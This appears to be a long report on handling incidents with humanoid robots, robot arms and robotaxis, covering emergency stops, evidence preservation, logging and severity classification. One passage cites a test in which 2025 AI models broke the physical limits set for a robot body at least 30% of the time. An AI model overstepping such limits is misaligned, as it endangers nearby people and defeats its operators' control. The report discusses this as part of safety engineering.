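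The safety function was triggered when something broke the light beam or someone pressed the button. Either one had to bring the robot to a stable, balanced standstill, and the robot could not move again until a person reset the system manually. The robot also had to stand still if the radio link failed. It had its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the researchers left this out of the safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was.

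For comparison, the study uses a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two monitored switches called contactors cut the power. The whole chain has a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 136 million hours. Instead of contactors, the humanoid relies on a radio message, a program on the robot's computer and the software that keeps it balanced. Nobody has established a failure rate for that part, so none can be calculated for the complete system.

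The researchers also broke down the time between a person crossing the light curtain and the robot standing still.

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain reacts | 11 | Data sheet |
| The safety controller receives the signal | 4–10 | Settings |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 | Measurement |
| The radio message arrives | 30–39 normally, 192 at most | Settings and measurement |
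| The robot processes the command | 5–20 | Measurement |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 | Video measurement |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, most of it for the robot's own movement. The stages add up to that total at the normal radio delay, but they add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the delay reaches the full 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost.

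These times determine how far the light curtain must be from the robot. The standard formula assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so a stopping time of 1.1 seconds requires almost 1.8 metres, and 1.3 seconds requires about 2.1. Both distances are longer than the short side of the test cell. If the robot is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second, the distance grows by more than half a metre. A humanoid that stops slowly needs a lot of empty floor, even for a simple job like moving a cube.

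In the main experiment, the researchers interrupted communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection or stopping the safety controller. They tested each method three times. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot that fell in one of every five such stops would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 12 without falling.

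The study covers one robot, one task and one protected area. It leaves several measurements to later work, including how stopping distance changes with speed, how often the system stops without reason, and how much data loss the radio link can tolerate. Stopping the robot while it is handling the cube could also leave the cube in an uncertain position.

Stopping a humanoid robot more abruptly doesn't always make it safer, because a very abrupt stop can leave the robot unable to recover its balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, so the safety distance has to allow for this slower stop.

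The stop category is also unsettled. Ding and colleagues tentatively say that the halt resembles category 1, but it fits category 2 at least as well while the robot stands and balances under power. The classification depends on whether and when the power eventually shuts off, which they have not verified.

An operator therefore has no way to stop this humanoid that both keeps it upright and works without its computer. The study suggests limiting its walking speed to one it can recover from, and treating a failure of the balancing software as a fall that needs physical protection. That protection could be a safety tether or a clear area wider than the robot's height. Other researchers have trained a monitor to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to intervene before it loses that ability, but the monitor outputs a probability, so it can't guarantee a safe stop. ISO, the international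 standards body, is drafting a standard for robots that balance dynamically, as Eide and Holt (2026) note in *ARC*.

On some legged robots, such as the model described in Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the emergency button makes all the joints resist movement, so the robot may settle to the floor instead of collapsing. The manual tells users to allow a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and more on a slope. It also warns against using the button for everyday stops, because the robot loses controlled stability each time.

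A safe state that needs power also has a time limit. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* describes robotaxis that stood in San Francisco traffic in July 2026 until some ran out of battery. A humanoid waiting for help should sit or kneel before its battery runs out. According to Skild AI's *Common symptoms*, the GO2 robot dog already sits down automatically in autonomous mode when its battery falls to 20% or a motor reaches 75°C.

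### When further movement is justified

*Safety*, a set of procedures attributed to Skild AI, favors software stops and reserves the physical emergency stop mainly for dramatic hazards, such as a robot that has fallen over or is kicking its legs. Even then, it tells staff to stop the robot from a distance if they can and to approach a thrashing robot only as a last resort. Favoring software stops is sensible for a robot dog, which can sit down safely on command. But the physical button is hardest to reach when staff need it most, which is a good reason to have a remote emergency stop that works independently of the robot's main computer.

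Under this policy, the robot may move after a stop if a person can see it and has control of it. For example, when the robot can no longer determine its position, the operator ends the task, drives it to a known landmark and corrects its position on the map. The operator can steer by sight during that drive, but the robot must respond correctly to the controls, so the operator should test them with a small movement first.

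The rule for a lost connection is less convincing. The same document warns that the robot may carry on with its last command, but it tells the operator to approach and try to reconnect before pressing the physical stop. If the robot is still moving, the operator should press the physical stop before trying to reconnect, because reconnecting is a form of diagnosis and should wait until the robot has stopped.

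*ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would let the robot do more by itself. Eide and Holt set out a ladder of five steps for any exception:

1. Secure any object the robot is holding.
2. Announce what is happening.
3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the person responsible.
5. Wait for a human to intervene.

The ladder suits a hospital robot that meets a blocked corridor while carrying a tray. The robot has identified the problem, its controls still work, and moving aside clears the way for other people. Before it withdraws, it needs to confirm its position, that the route is clear, and that nobody is touching it or its load.

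After an unexplained movement, the robot may have none of this information. Securing the object and withdrawing would then be two more movements by a controller that nobody trusts, and tightening the grip could injure someone whose hand is caught. Eide and Holt also cite a Google DeepMind test in which leading models from 2025 broke the physical limits set for a particular robot body at least 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result is still a reason to have an independent system check the withdrawal.

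The proposal requires robots to follow the ladder and counts departures against their record. In its example, a robot needs a score of at least 98% to earn more autonomy. As written, a robot that froze after an unexplained swing might lose points for the right decision. The ladder needs an exception for faults in the robot's own movement, so that the robot stops where it is and calls for help. The thresholds are proposals without field data, so this exception could still be added.

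Self-driving cars have the strongest case for moving before they stop, because stopping in a live traffic lane is dangerous. EU law defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and a minimal risk manoeuvre as the driving that gets the car there. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also allows a second, slower movement. Once the car has stopped, an operator on board, or a remote operator if it is safe, may ask the software to drive to a better place nearby, using whatever functions still work, at no more than 6 kilometres per hour. Moving 100 metres at that speed takes a minute, which may still be much safer than waiting 20 minutes in the lane.

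In June 2026 the United Nations adopted international rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026), which use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car in this condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It can stop in the lane, on the shoulder, at a spot off the highway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the car can still do.

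A car can therefore meet the definition while its passengers remain in danger. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped one evening in spring 2026 because of what police called a system malfunction. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

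Under the UN rules, a manufacturer might not have to report such a stop as a failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering body that helped shape the rules, argued in April 2026 that they require a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. SAE also noted that the rules never define an unsafe stopping place. An operator should count these stops anyway, because they show how often the car's fallback leaves people exposed.

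Before a damaged or malfunctioning car moves to a better place to stop, it must check that its brakes and steering still work, that the route is clear and that nobody is against or underneath it. The last check matters most after a collision. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that had just hit a pedestrian tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. If the car cannot rule out that someone is underneath, it should stay where it is with its hazard lights on, even in a lane with moving traffic, until a person has looked under it.

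## Securing the scene and preserving the evidence

Between the stop and the first judgement of severity, staff have four jobs, in this order: help anyone who is hurt, keep the machine stopped, isolate it from networks if they doubt where its commands came from, and record what happened. Staff should not delay first aid to save evidence, even though some of it disappears within minutes.

### People first, then the machine

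Skild AI's *Incident response (LGA)*, the airport version of the procedure attributed to the company, tells staff to respond to an injury by giving first aid or calling 911, notifying management, filing the report and then preserving the scene "if possible". Preserving the scene comes too late in that list, because someone may have moved the robot by the time the report is finished. A colleague who isn't needed for first aid can keep people away from the scene and photograph it straight away.

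Rescuers may have to change the scene, and nobody should delay them to preserve evidence. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out an accident to a warehouse worker in a powered suit. In the scenario, the paramedic could not move the man's injured arm because the suit had stiffened, and removing the suit took time. Manufacturers can prepare rescuers for such problems. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires instructions to cover, where applicable, what to do after an accident and how to free people quickly and gently. Manufacturers must comply by 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan (2026). Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* has symbols for the robotaxi's high-voltage parts and for cutting a cable.

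Once the machine has stopped, one named person should control the power switch until the incident lead takes over. A cleaner or a remote colleague may not know why the machine is off.

The third job depends on whether the movement could have come from an intruder, which is hard to tell early on. Salfati and Pease (2022), in *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, a US government guide for industrial control systems, note that malfunctions are much more common than attacks but start with similar symptoms. Staff who treat every fault as an attack will wear out the response team, but they will miss the early stages of a real attack if they never suspect one. As a compromise, the guide recommends that maintenance staff and security analysts contact each other at the start and close the event as a malfunction only if both agree. An arm that swings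 without a logged command is a good reason for the two groups to talk.

If staff are unsure where the commands are coming from, they should cut the motor power before they disconnect the network, because some robots keep following their last command when they lose the connection. Once the motors are off, security staff may have a minute to save a list of open connections before disconnecting, but they should disconnect immediately if an intruder could reach other machines. Salfati and Pease also advise sharing as little detail as possible over any external network an attacker could be monitoring.

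### Cutting power without erasing memory

Volatile memory keeps its contents only while a computer has power. It can hold running programs, open connections and recent sensor readings that no log has saved. Salfati and Pease warn that even a reset can erase a workstation's memory. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) notes that some robot components keep whole file systems in volatile memory, so cutting the power erases those files too.

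An experiment on a simulated robot running the original ROS shows what evidence an investigator could lose. Researchers used an attack tool to remove a program from the system's list of active programs, although the program kept running. A copy of the system's memory revealed which program was missing from the list, as well as the command that had removed it and the time, to the second. The setup was very simple and the copying tool was already installed, so an operator at a real accident shouldn't count on the same result.

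If the computer might still move the machine and someone is within reach, the operator should cut all the power, even though the contents of the computer's memory will be lost. A better design gives the motors and the computers separate power supplies, so that an emergency stop can cut off the motors and leave the memory intact. A computer that draws 50 watts from a battery with 200 watt-hours left will run for four hours, which is usually long enough for a specialist to copy its memory. The computer should not be left running on a damaged lithium battery, which can catch fire.

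Some data will be lost anyway. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in AI systems by how quickly it disappears. The AI chip's memory goes first, since the next request may overwrite it and current tools can rarely recover it. The full input to the model goes next. Logs last longer. The model's weights and training data last longest, but they usually belong to the developer, not to the company that had the accident. The ranking covers AI systems in general, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their workflow on a collection of real investigations. For robots, it still means that the log has to capture the model's inputs and outputs as they occur, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

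### Logs that survive the incident

The log also needs protection from the system it describes. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents write to a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. The paper recommends storage that only accepts new entries or reveals tampering. A draft European standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), also covers logging and evidence collection for machinery.

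*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot moves. Each entry carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental corruption. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so an intruder who changed an entry could calculate a new one to match. An operator worried about intruders would need digital signatures or a second copy stored elsewhere.

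When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives typical capacities of 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft recorder and as little as 30 seconds for one in a car. If a robot's recorder holds 30 minutes of data and keeps running through a 40-minute rescue, it will overwrite its record of the accident. The stop should automatically trigger the saving of a protected copy of the data.

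That copy should start at the beginning of the task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) explains that an early mistake about an object or a plan can have no effect until the robot touches something much later. The copy should also continue well past the first impact. Cruise, for example, discovered late that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

Differences between devices' clocks are easy to overlook and can reverse the apparent order of events. If the arm's clock runs 300 milliseconds behind the network recorder's, a movement that began 100 milliseconds after a command will appear to have begun 200 milliseconds before it. An investigator could then rule out the command that caused the movement. Salfati and Pease recommend synchronising devices to a common source such as GPS or a network time server. Under the black-box draft, the recorder stores both the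 robot's time and its own, in case they differ. Staff without either arrangement can photograph each screen's clock beside a phone showing the time before they switch anything off. The photographs are accurate enough to catch an error of several seconds.

### What to save

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists most of the following items as things a robot's log should identify. Each one answers a different question.

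| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model and software version | Which system acted, and which other machines run it? |
| Configuration, such as speed limits, tools and calibration | Was the machine set up correctly for this task? |
| Sensor data, including video | What did the machine detect, and what was really there? |
| Proposed commands | What did the model ask for? |
| Executed commands and measured motion | What reached the actuators, and did they follow it? |
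| Identity and permissions of each sender | Who gave the command, and were they allowed to? |
| Operator actions and transfers of control | Who was in charge, and when did someone intervene? |
| Times and clock differences | In what order did everything happen? |

The proposed and executed commands need separate entries because the planner or a safety limit may have changed the model's request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also suggests that developers of AI agents record the plans an agent rejected. Those plans could show an investigator whether the model considered a safer movement.

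The model version is the item of evidence most likely to change unnoticed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. Without it, an investigator may examine a model that the supplier has already updated. Until such a tool exists, the operator can pause automatic updates. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the operator should ask the supplier the same day to keep that version and its logs.

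Investigators should work from copies. Salfati and Pease recommend calculating a hash for each file, a value that changes if the file does, and storing the hashes separately. They also recommend keeping a chain of custody, a record of who handled each item, when and why. This takes little time and helps if the manufacturer and the operator later disagree about who was at fault for the accident.

Winfield and colleagues' mock accident shows how much one missing set of readings can matter. A worker in a powered suit collapsed while lifting a box, and his manager thought he had made a wrong movement because he was upset after an argument. The suit's recorder stored 12 values once a second, and all of them dropped to zero when he collapsed, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were much less sure whether he had pushed a colleague during the argument.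 The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

One reading a second would be too slow for the warehouse arm. At 1 metre per second, a half-metre swing takes half a second, so the whole movement could fall between two readings.

### Two log entries for one swing

The black-box draft has one field for the value demanded of an actuator and another for its actual value. Suppose the warehouse arm has a reach of 1 metre and its base joint was holding still at 10 degrees. A half-metre swing turns the joint by about 29 degrees, to 39. The two entries recorded just after the swing could look like this:

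| Cause | Demanded angle | Actual angle |
|---|---|---|
| Motor or brake fault | 10° | 39° |
| False command to the controller | 39° | 39° |

In the first case, the joint moved even though the controller had commanded it to stay still. Engineers should start with the motor, its drive and the brake, although someone could also have sent a signal straight to the drive. In the second case, the joint moved as the controller commanded, so engineers should then trace where the controller's instructions came from.

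The planner's log has no entry for the swing. The two main explanations are that another sender issued the command or that the entry was lost. Sequence numbers can help distinguish them, because a jump from 5,011 to 5,013 in the planner's entries means one is missing, while an unbroken sequence makes another sender more likely.

Both entries could also read 10 degrees while the arm plainly points somewhere else. This suggests a slipped encoder, and a photograph of the arm where it stopped may be the only evidence. If someone pushes the arm back to its usual position before taking the photograph, both the log and the arm will look normal.

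The draft standard makes both of these fields optional and has no dedicated field for the sender. A recorder could comply fully and still not help explain the swing. An operator buying a recorder should ask for all three fields.

### Who does what under the Skild procedure

Under the procedure attributed to Skild, the on-site operator does the physical work and handles any contact with the site's authorities. The remote operator files the report, analyses the system's data and coordinates with engineers. This division suits evidence work because the remote operator can save logs while the on-site operator deals with people and the robot. After a collision or an injury, staff notify management directly, without waiting for the report.

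The report form has fields for the time, place, activity, control mode, symptoms, corrective actions and surroundings, plus photographs if available. These details are enough to find the event in the logs, but filling in the form doesn't preserve the logs. The form could also include the software and model versions and a link to the saved data. The remote operator has to describe the scene on the form, but only the on-site operator saw it, so the on-site operator should write a few lines too.

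The procedure has staff reposition a fallen robot but does not include a step for photographing it first. Staff could also be reluctant to take photographs because onboarding guidance for Pittsburgh, attributed to Skild AI, bans photographs of the company's machines and of anything inside its office, with immediate removal as the penalty. A company can have good reasons for such a ban, but it should include an exception for incidents.

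In the airport manual attributed to Skild, the on-site operator tells the remote operator before changing a battery and waits for an acknowledgement. Doing the same before any non-urgent shutdown after an incident would give the remote operator time to save data.

### Restarts and late accounts

Restarting the machine to see whether the fault recurs is probably the most tempting mistake. A restart can erase the memory, install a waiting update and begin to overwrite the log. It can also expose people to the same fault. If the machine then behaves normally, the operator has lost evidence and learned very little. A test can wait until someone has copied the data and everyone is out of the machine's reach.

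Witnesses' memories also change. Once colleagues have agreed that the robot "went for" someone, it is hard to find out what each of them saw. The incident lead should take a short account from each witness separately, on the same day and before anyone watches the video. It is useful to ask where the person was standing, what they heard, what they touched and in what order. What they touched and the order matter most for interpreting the logs, because a witness who pressed a button or unplugged a cable may have produced some of the strange entries.

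For some machines, changing the system too early will also be illegal. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must inform the authorities before investigating a serious incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that the Commission's guidance gives examples of such changes, including replacing or reconfiguring components directly involved, overwriting datasets and disabling monitoring tools. A provider that needs to repair a dangerous fault across a fleet can still preserve evidence by keeping an exact copy of the old version and, where possible, leaving the machine from the incident unrepaired.

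## How incidents are classified, and by whom

A company classifies an incident to decide whom to wake, whom else to tell, how many machines to stop, and who may restart them. Companies use many labels for their classes (the robotaxi company Cruise used Sev-1 and Sev-0, for example), but a label is useful only if staff can tell those four things from it. The class does not determine whether the law requires a report, because each law sets its own threshold.

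If the unexplained swing of the warehouse arm gets too low a class, a shift supervisor may restart the arm before anyone has checked the other arms that run the same software. If the class is too high, the company may wake five people and halt a warehouse because of a loose cable.

Software can make the initial classification. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes fleet software at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics that has an on-call rotation, and recommends paging staff automatically. Automatic paging needs a rule simple enough for software to apply before any human has looked at the event.

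### Skild's ladder and the ARC proposal

The procedure attributed to Skild has a four-step ladder, and the airport version from Skild AI changes the top two steps. *ARC*, proposed by Eide and Holt, has three levels.

| Step | Skild, general | Skild, airport | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost position, missed waypoint, brief overheating: report, then resume once resolved | Much the same | S1, a procedural deviation without injury: log it |
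| 2 | Collision, fall, visible damage: report, and stay out of use until cleared | Hardware anomaly: the same response | S2, a minor injury or near miss: automatic suspension |
| 3 | Injury, property damage, involvement of security or the airport: tell management first | Zone violation, contact with security, other public event: tell management first | S3, an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person: automatic revocation and mandatory reporting |
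| 4 | The same issue over several shifts: escalate it as a pattern | Injury or property damage: first aid, management, report, preserve the scene | None |

The airport ladder ranks a robot that enters an unapproved zone above one that has fallen over, even if the first robot harms nothing. The reason is largely commercial, since a zone violation can jeopardise the deployment. This ranking is a sensible basis for deciding when to notify management, but a poor measure of danger.

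Neither version of the ladder has a clear place for unexplained movement. Staff must report "unexpected behavior", but if an arm swings without hitting anything or damaging itself, an operator could reasonably treat the swing as a standard issue and resume work. Collisions are also ambiguous, because the general ladder lists them with hardware anomalies, while Skild's *Escalation* treats them as public-facing incidents that go to management before anyone fills in a form. *Escalation* is a draft and lacks the names of several site contacts, so a night shift told to call the site coordinator may have no number to call.

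Eide and Holt propose that an incident's class directly determine whether a robot keeps its permission, which covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. An S2 incident suspends the permission and an S3 incident revokes it, without waiting for a manager to decide. This removes one opportunity to argue that an event wasn't serious, but it gives people a reason to dispute the classification. For example, a robot on probation cannot earn its full permission while an S2 incident remains unresolved, so its owner has a reason to call a near miss a procedural deviation.

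The classification can also depend on luck. If a worker at the next bench has to step back, the warehouse swing is a near miss and the arm loses its permission, but if the worker is at lunch, the same fault might only be logged. Each permission covers a single robot, so the suspension would not apply to the arms beside it, even if they run the same model.

### How aviation scores an accident that did not happen

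An EU regulation sets out a scale for scoring an aviation event by the accident it could have become. *The common European risk classification scheme*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives the full method.

The analyst first identifies the worst likely accident and gives it a letter. E means injuries that are not life-changing, I means a single death or a life-changing injury, and M, S and X mean progressively more deaths. The analyst then examines eight barriers that can prevent an accident, each with a weight from 1 (for a late recovery, for example) to 5 (for sound equipment design). The analyst adds up the weights of only the barrier that stopped the accident and any working barriers behind it, then converts the total, which can range from 0 to 18, to a digit from 0 to 9. A 0 means that no barrier remained and the accident happened.

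The scale is for aviation, but applying it to a warehouse arm shows how it works:

| Event | Weights that count | Score | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong arm kills a worker | None | I0 | 10,000 |
| A strong arm swings, and the worker steps back just in time | Late recovery (1) | I1 | 1,000 |
| A weak arm, which can only bruise, hits the worker | None | E0 | 1,000 |
| A light curtain stops the strong arm, and the analyst assumes nothing else would have | Warning system (3) | I2 | 100 |
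| The same, but the analyst assumes two further barriers would have worked | Warning system (3), late recovery (1), protections (1) | I3 | 10 |

The scale gives a near miss with a strong robot arm the same score as a bruise from a weak one. This is much better than counting only injuries, because how quickly a worker reacted can't be used to predict how the arm will behave next time.

The last two rows describe the same event, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumed. When information is missing, the scheme allows the analyst to assume either that a barrier failed or that it held. This choice also determines whether the event falls in the scheme's yellow zone, for elevated risk, or its green one.

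The aviation score does not reflect whether other aircraft share the fault. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) partly covers this. Raters can add a level for a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards. The scale has seven levels, and an event without actual consequences can reach Level 3. NEI Magazine's examples include a 1989 fire at Vandellòs in Spain, which disabled safety systems and was rated Level 3 as a near accident, and a 2006 common-cause failure at Forsmark in Sweden, which was rated Level 2.

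INES exists to inform the public. ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale* (2021), a guide from the UK's nuclear regulator, repeats international advice against using INES to direct an emergency response. A robot operator can use the reasoning behind both scales, but its own incident classes have to specify what staff should do.

### Four questions

An operator could build a scheme from four questions. The version here is an illustration, not a standard or any company's procedure.

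1. What harm occurred?
2. What harm was plausible?
3. Is the cause known?
4. Could other machines share it?

The first two answers set the class, and the worse of the two counts.

| Class | Worst harm that occurred or was plausible | Who must know | Who may allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A scratch or a short delay | The shift supervisor, from the written report | The on-site operator |
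| Medium | An injury that needs only first aid, or costly damage | The incident lead, during the same shift | The incident lead |
| High | An injury that needs medical treatment, or a death | The incident lead, the architect and management, at any hour | The architect and a second person from outside the design team |

"Plausible" needs a limit, because people can imagine a way for almost any event to cause a death. A workable test is to imagine the same movement with people standing where they normally stand. In a warehouse, that includes the worker at the next bench but not a toddler, who would be included in a shopping mall. Staff can assume that a safeguard would have prevented the harm only if it is independent of the fault and they have checked that it works.

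Taking the worse answer is better than adding scores together. The research project Failure First scored 38 incidents on physical harm, scale, autonomy, the weakness of the regulatory response, and how easily the failure could happen again, with up to four points for each factor. Vandalism of delivery robots scored 14 out of 20, the same as a surgical robot system associated with more than 274 reported deaths, mainly because vandals can strike any unprotected robot. No incident scored below 7. That may be partly because the incidents came from public databases, which rarely record trivial events, but an operator can't use a scale with no minor incidents to decide which ones can wait until morning.

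The answer to the fourth question determines how many machines stop, and is better kept separate from the incident's class. A worn brake that drops a heavy arm can be a high-class incident that affects one machine. An update that makes 200 cleaning robots lose their position for a second may produce 200 low-class incidents but is still a good reason to withdraw the update everywhere. Bogle and Corpuz borrow the software engineering term "blast radius" for how far a failure spreads, and warn that dependence on a cloud service enlarges it.

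When nobody has found the cause of an issue, knowing that it has recurred can be enough to answer the fourth question. The step for repeated issues is therefore the best feature of Skild's general ladder. The airport version's ladder has no such step.

### When nobody knows the cause

The third question decides whether staff may lower the class. Until someone explains an event, it keeps the class of the worst harm the machine could plausibly do.

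The rule exists because engineers cannot judge from a single event how severe a fault could become unless they know its cause. If they know that a loose connector made an arm twitch by 2 centimetres, they can work out how far the same fault could ever move it. Without knowing the cause, they cannot rule out a much larger movement next time, so the plausible harm has to cover the arm's full reach and force.

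Giving unexplained events a high class also gives people a reason to investigate, because they can lower the class by finding the cause. If the class were low, the quickest way back to work would be to stop looking. A class that was too high is also much easier to correct than one that was too low. By the time someone discovers that a class was too low, the arm may be back at work with a new software version and an overwritten log. Nuclear operators issue a provisional rating while the facts are uncertain, then a final one with an explanation of any difference, and robot operators could do the same.

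One good objection to the rule is the workload. If each robot in a fleet of 200 makes one unexplained movement every 100 days, the company will have an average of two incidents a day classified as high, and the people on call will soon stop taking them seriously. Another is that learned controllers sometimes do things that nobody can ever explain, so an incident could stay classified as high indefinitely. A third is that a team that needs only an explanation to restart is likely to find a convincing one, whether or not it is correct.

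*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* favours a more proportionate response, based on how severe the consequences could be and how much physical margin remains. Minor uncertainty might require only a lower speed, while the loss of a trusted position estimate might require an immediate fallback. An article in The Robot Report similarly argues that better monitoring can contain the affected part of a system without needlessly stopping the whole fleet.

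These objections apply more strongly to a rule that stops every machine whenever a cause is unknown than to a rule that keeps the class high, because a high class can still lead to a narrow stop. The workload is also limited. A small robot that cannot injure anyone has a low plausible harm, so its unexplained movements stay in a low class. An operator can also handle repeated movements with the same symptoms as one open incident, provided that somebody checks that they match.

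When nobody can explain the behaviour, the operator needs a way to lower the incident's class without finding the cause. A reasonable one is to limit the possible harm, for example with a fence or a speed limit that the model cannot change. The record should still describe the event as unexplained, so that a second occurrence gets a quick response.

The operator has to define "explained" strictly, so that a convincing story is not enough. The explanation should fit the logs and rule out the main alternatives, and engineers should reproduce the fault where possible. People easily skip this step. Failure First, for example, presents the balance theory of the Unitree H1's thrashing as proven without citing a log from the robot, and an explanation like that would not be enough to lower an incident's class.

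### Why the architect classifies

The on-site operator has to classify the incident first because nobody else is there. The operator only needs to judge whether the machine hurt or could have hurt someone, and whether they can explain what it did. If the operator is unsure about either, the incident should start in a high severity class. Someone then has to confirm or change the class, usually within hours. The system's architect is often the best person to do this because a problem in one part of a system can cause symptoms in another.

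If a robot's gripper closes 3 centimetres to the left of a box, a mechanic might suspect a bent finger and a vision engineer might suspect the camera. Bogle and Corpuz report that Agility Robotics uses one platform to deliver software, models, calibrations and credentials to machines over the air. With a system like that, a wrong calibration file would look like a mechanical fault on every robot that received it. Mechanics at ten sites could each file a low-class report about a bent finger, and only someone who knows how calibrations reach the robots would think to connect the reports.

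Agility's platform also manages safety systems and chargers. If an operator's robots and safety devices depend on the same update service, one bad update might affect both a robot and the device that should stop it. A specialist in only robots or only safety devices could easily overlook this. The architect should know which safeguards are independent, and the answer to the second question depends on this knowledge.

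Parts can also work correctly on their own and still form a dangerous system. A planner might command fast movements because its developers expect the controller to slow the arm near people, while the controller's developers expect the planner to do it. Each program passes its own tests, but neither slows the arm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes this kind of mismatch and advises against assigning responsibility only to the component with the last visible error.

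An architect whose company buys its model from a supplier may not know what changed in the latest version, or which other customers have reported the same behaviour. In that case, the architect should ask the supplier and assume in the meantime that every machine with that version could have the same fault.

### A check on the architect

The system's architect understands the design best but also has the most to lose if it is found unsafe. A high incident class can delay a product launch or lead to an expensive recall. Even an honest architect may read an ambiguous log as showing that a safeguard worked, because they designed it and expect it to work.

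The UK nuclear industry is a useful example. According to the regulator, ONR, the company that runs a nuclear site proposes the INES rating, but a national officer makes the final decision. The officer is an ONR inspector who does this job independently of ONR's normal supervision of the sites. The officer samples incident reports, asks for the reasoning behind doubtful ratings, and can impose a different rating as a last resort, after consulting the company and the chief inspector. Many transport companies lack the expertise to rate their own incidents, so a team at ONR does it for them. An international committee also reviews the published ratings and tells the officer if one looks wrong.

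A robot company could copy this arrangement on a small scale. The architect would write down the four answers and the reasons for them, and a second signatory from outside the design team would have to agree. Either could raise the class alone, but both would have to agree to lower it. If they disagreed, the higher class would apply until they reached agreement. In a start-up where one engineer is both architect and incident lead, the second signatory could be an outside engineer or the customer's safety manager.

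An independent safety officer, who does not report to the head of engineering, is a stronger check but costs more. The officer may have the opposite bias, toward stopping, since people rarely blame a safety officer for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. The officer also depends on the architect for technical facts, so the role works best when the officer challenges the architect's reasoning rather than replacing it.

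The second person should also review some low-class incidents, because any that were classified too low will be among them. Suppose a company files 200 low-class reports a month and four of them should have a higher class. A random sample of 20 has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. With a new sample each month, the chance of including at least one over six months is about 92%. The reviewer can improve these odds by looking first at reports of unexplained movement and at any incident whose class someone has lowered.

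Comparing first and final classes also shows whether the scheme works. If 95 of every 100 incidents first classed as high end up low, the first judgement is too cautious and people will start to ignore it. If several incidents first classed as low turn out to be serious, staff are probably choosing the low class because luck prevented harm.

### Five events

| Event | Harm that occurred | Plausible harm | Cause known? | What else may be exposed | First class |
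|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arm twitches in an empty cell | None | Serious injury to someone programming it | No | Arms with the same parts or software | High |
| An unlisted sender orders a correct movement | None | Serious injury | No | Every machine the sender can reach | High |
| Someone presses an emergency stop by mistake | None | A short delay | Yes | Nothing | Low |
| A humanoid kicks a child at a show | Minor injury | Serious injury | No | Other shows with a similar set-up | High |
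| A driverless car is stuck in a live lane | None | Death | Often not at first | Cars with the same software or map | High |

An empty cell makes a twitching robot arm less urgent but does not lower the incident's class, because people sometimes enter the cell to program the arm or clear a jam. If the arm is locked off and no similar arm is running near people, the call to the architect can wait until morning. The class would fall to low if an engineer found a loose connector and reproduced the twitch by moving it. Even if the cause remains unknown, the class could fall to medium if a tested gate switch cuts the power whenever someone enters and nobody ever works inside with the power on.

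The machine made a correct movement on a command from an unlisted sender. A check of the joints would find nothing wrong, but the sender could have ordered a dangerous movement instead, and the machine would presumably have obeyed. If the sender turns out to be a new scheduling server that an engineer forgot to list, the class could fall to medium. It should not fall to low until someone has found out why the machine accepted a sender it should have refused. If the machine had refused the command, the class could have started at medium, because the refusal would have shown that the safeguard worked.

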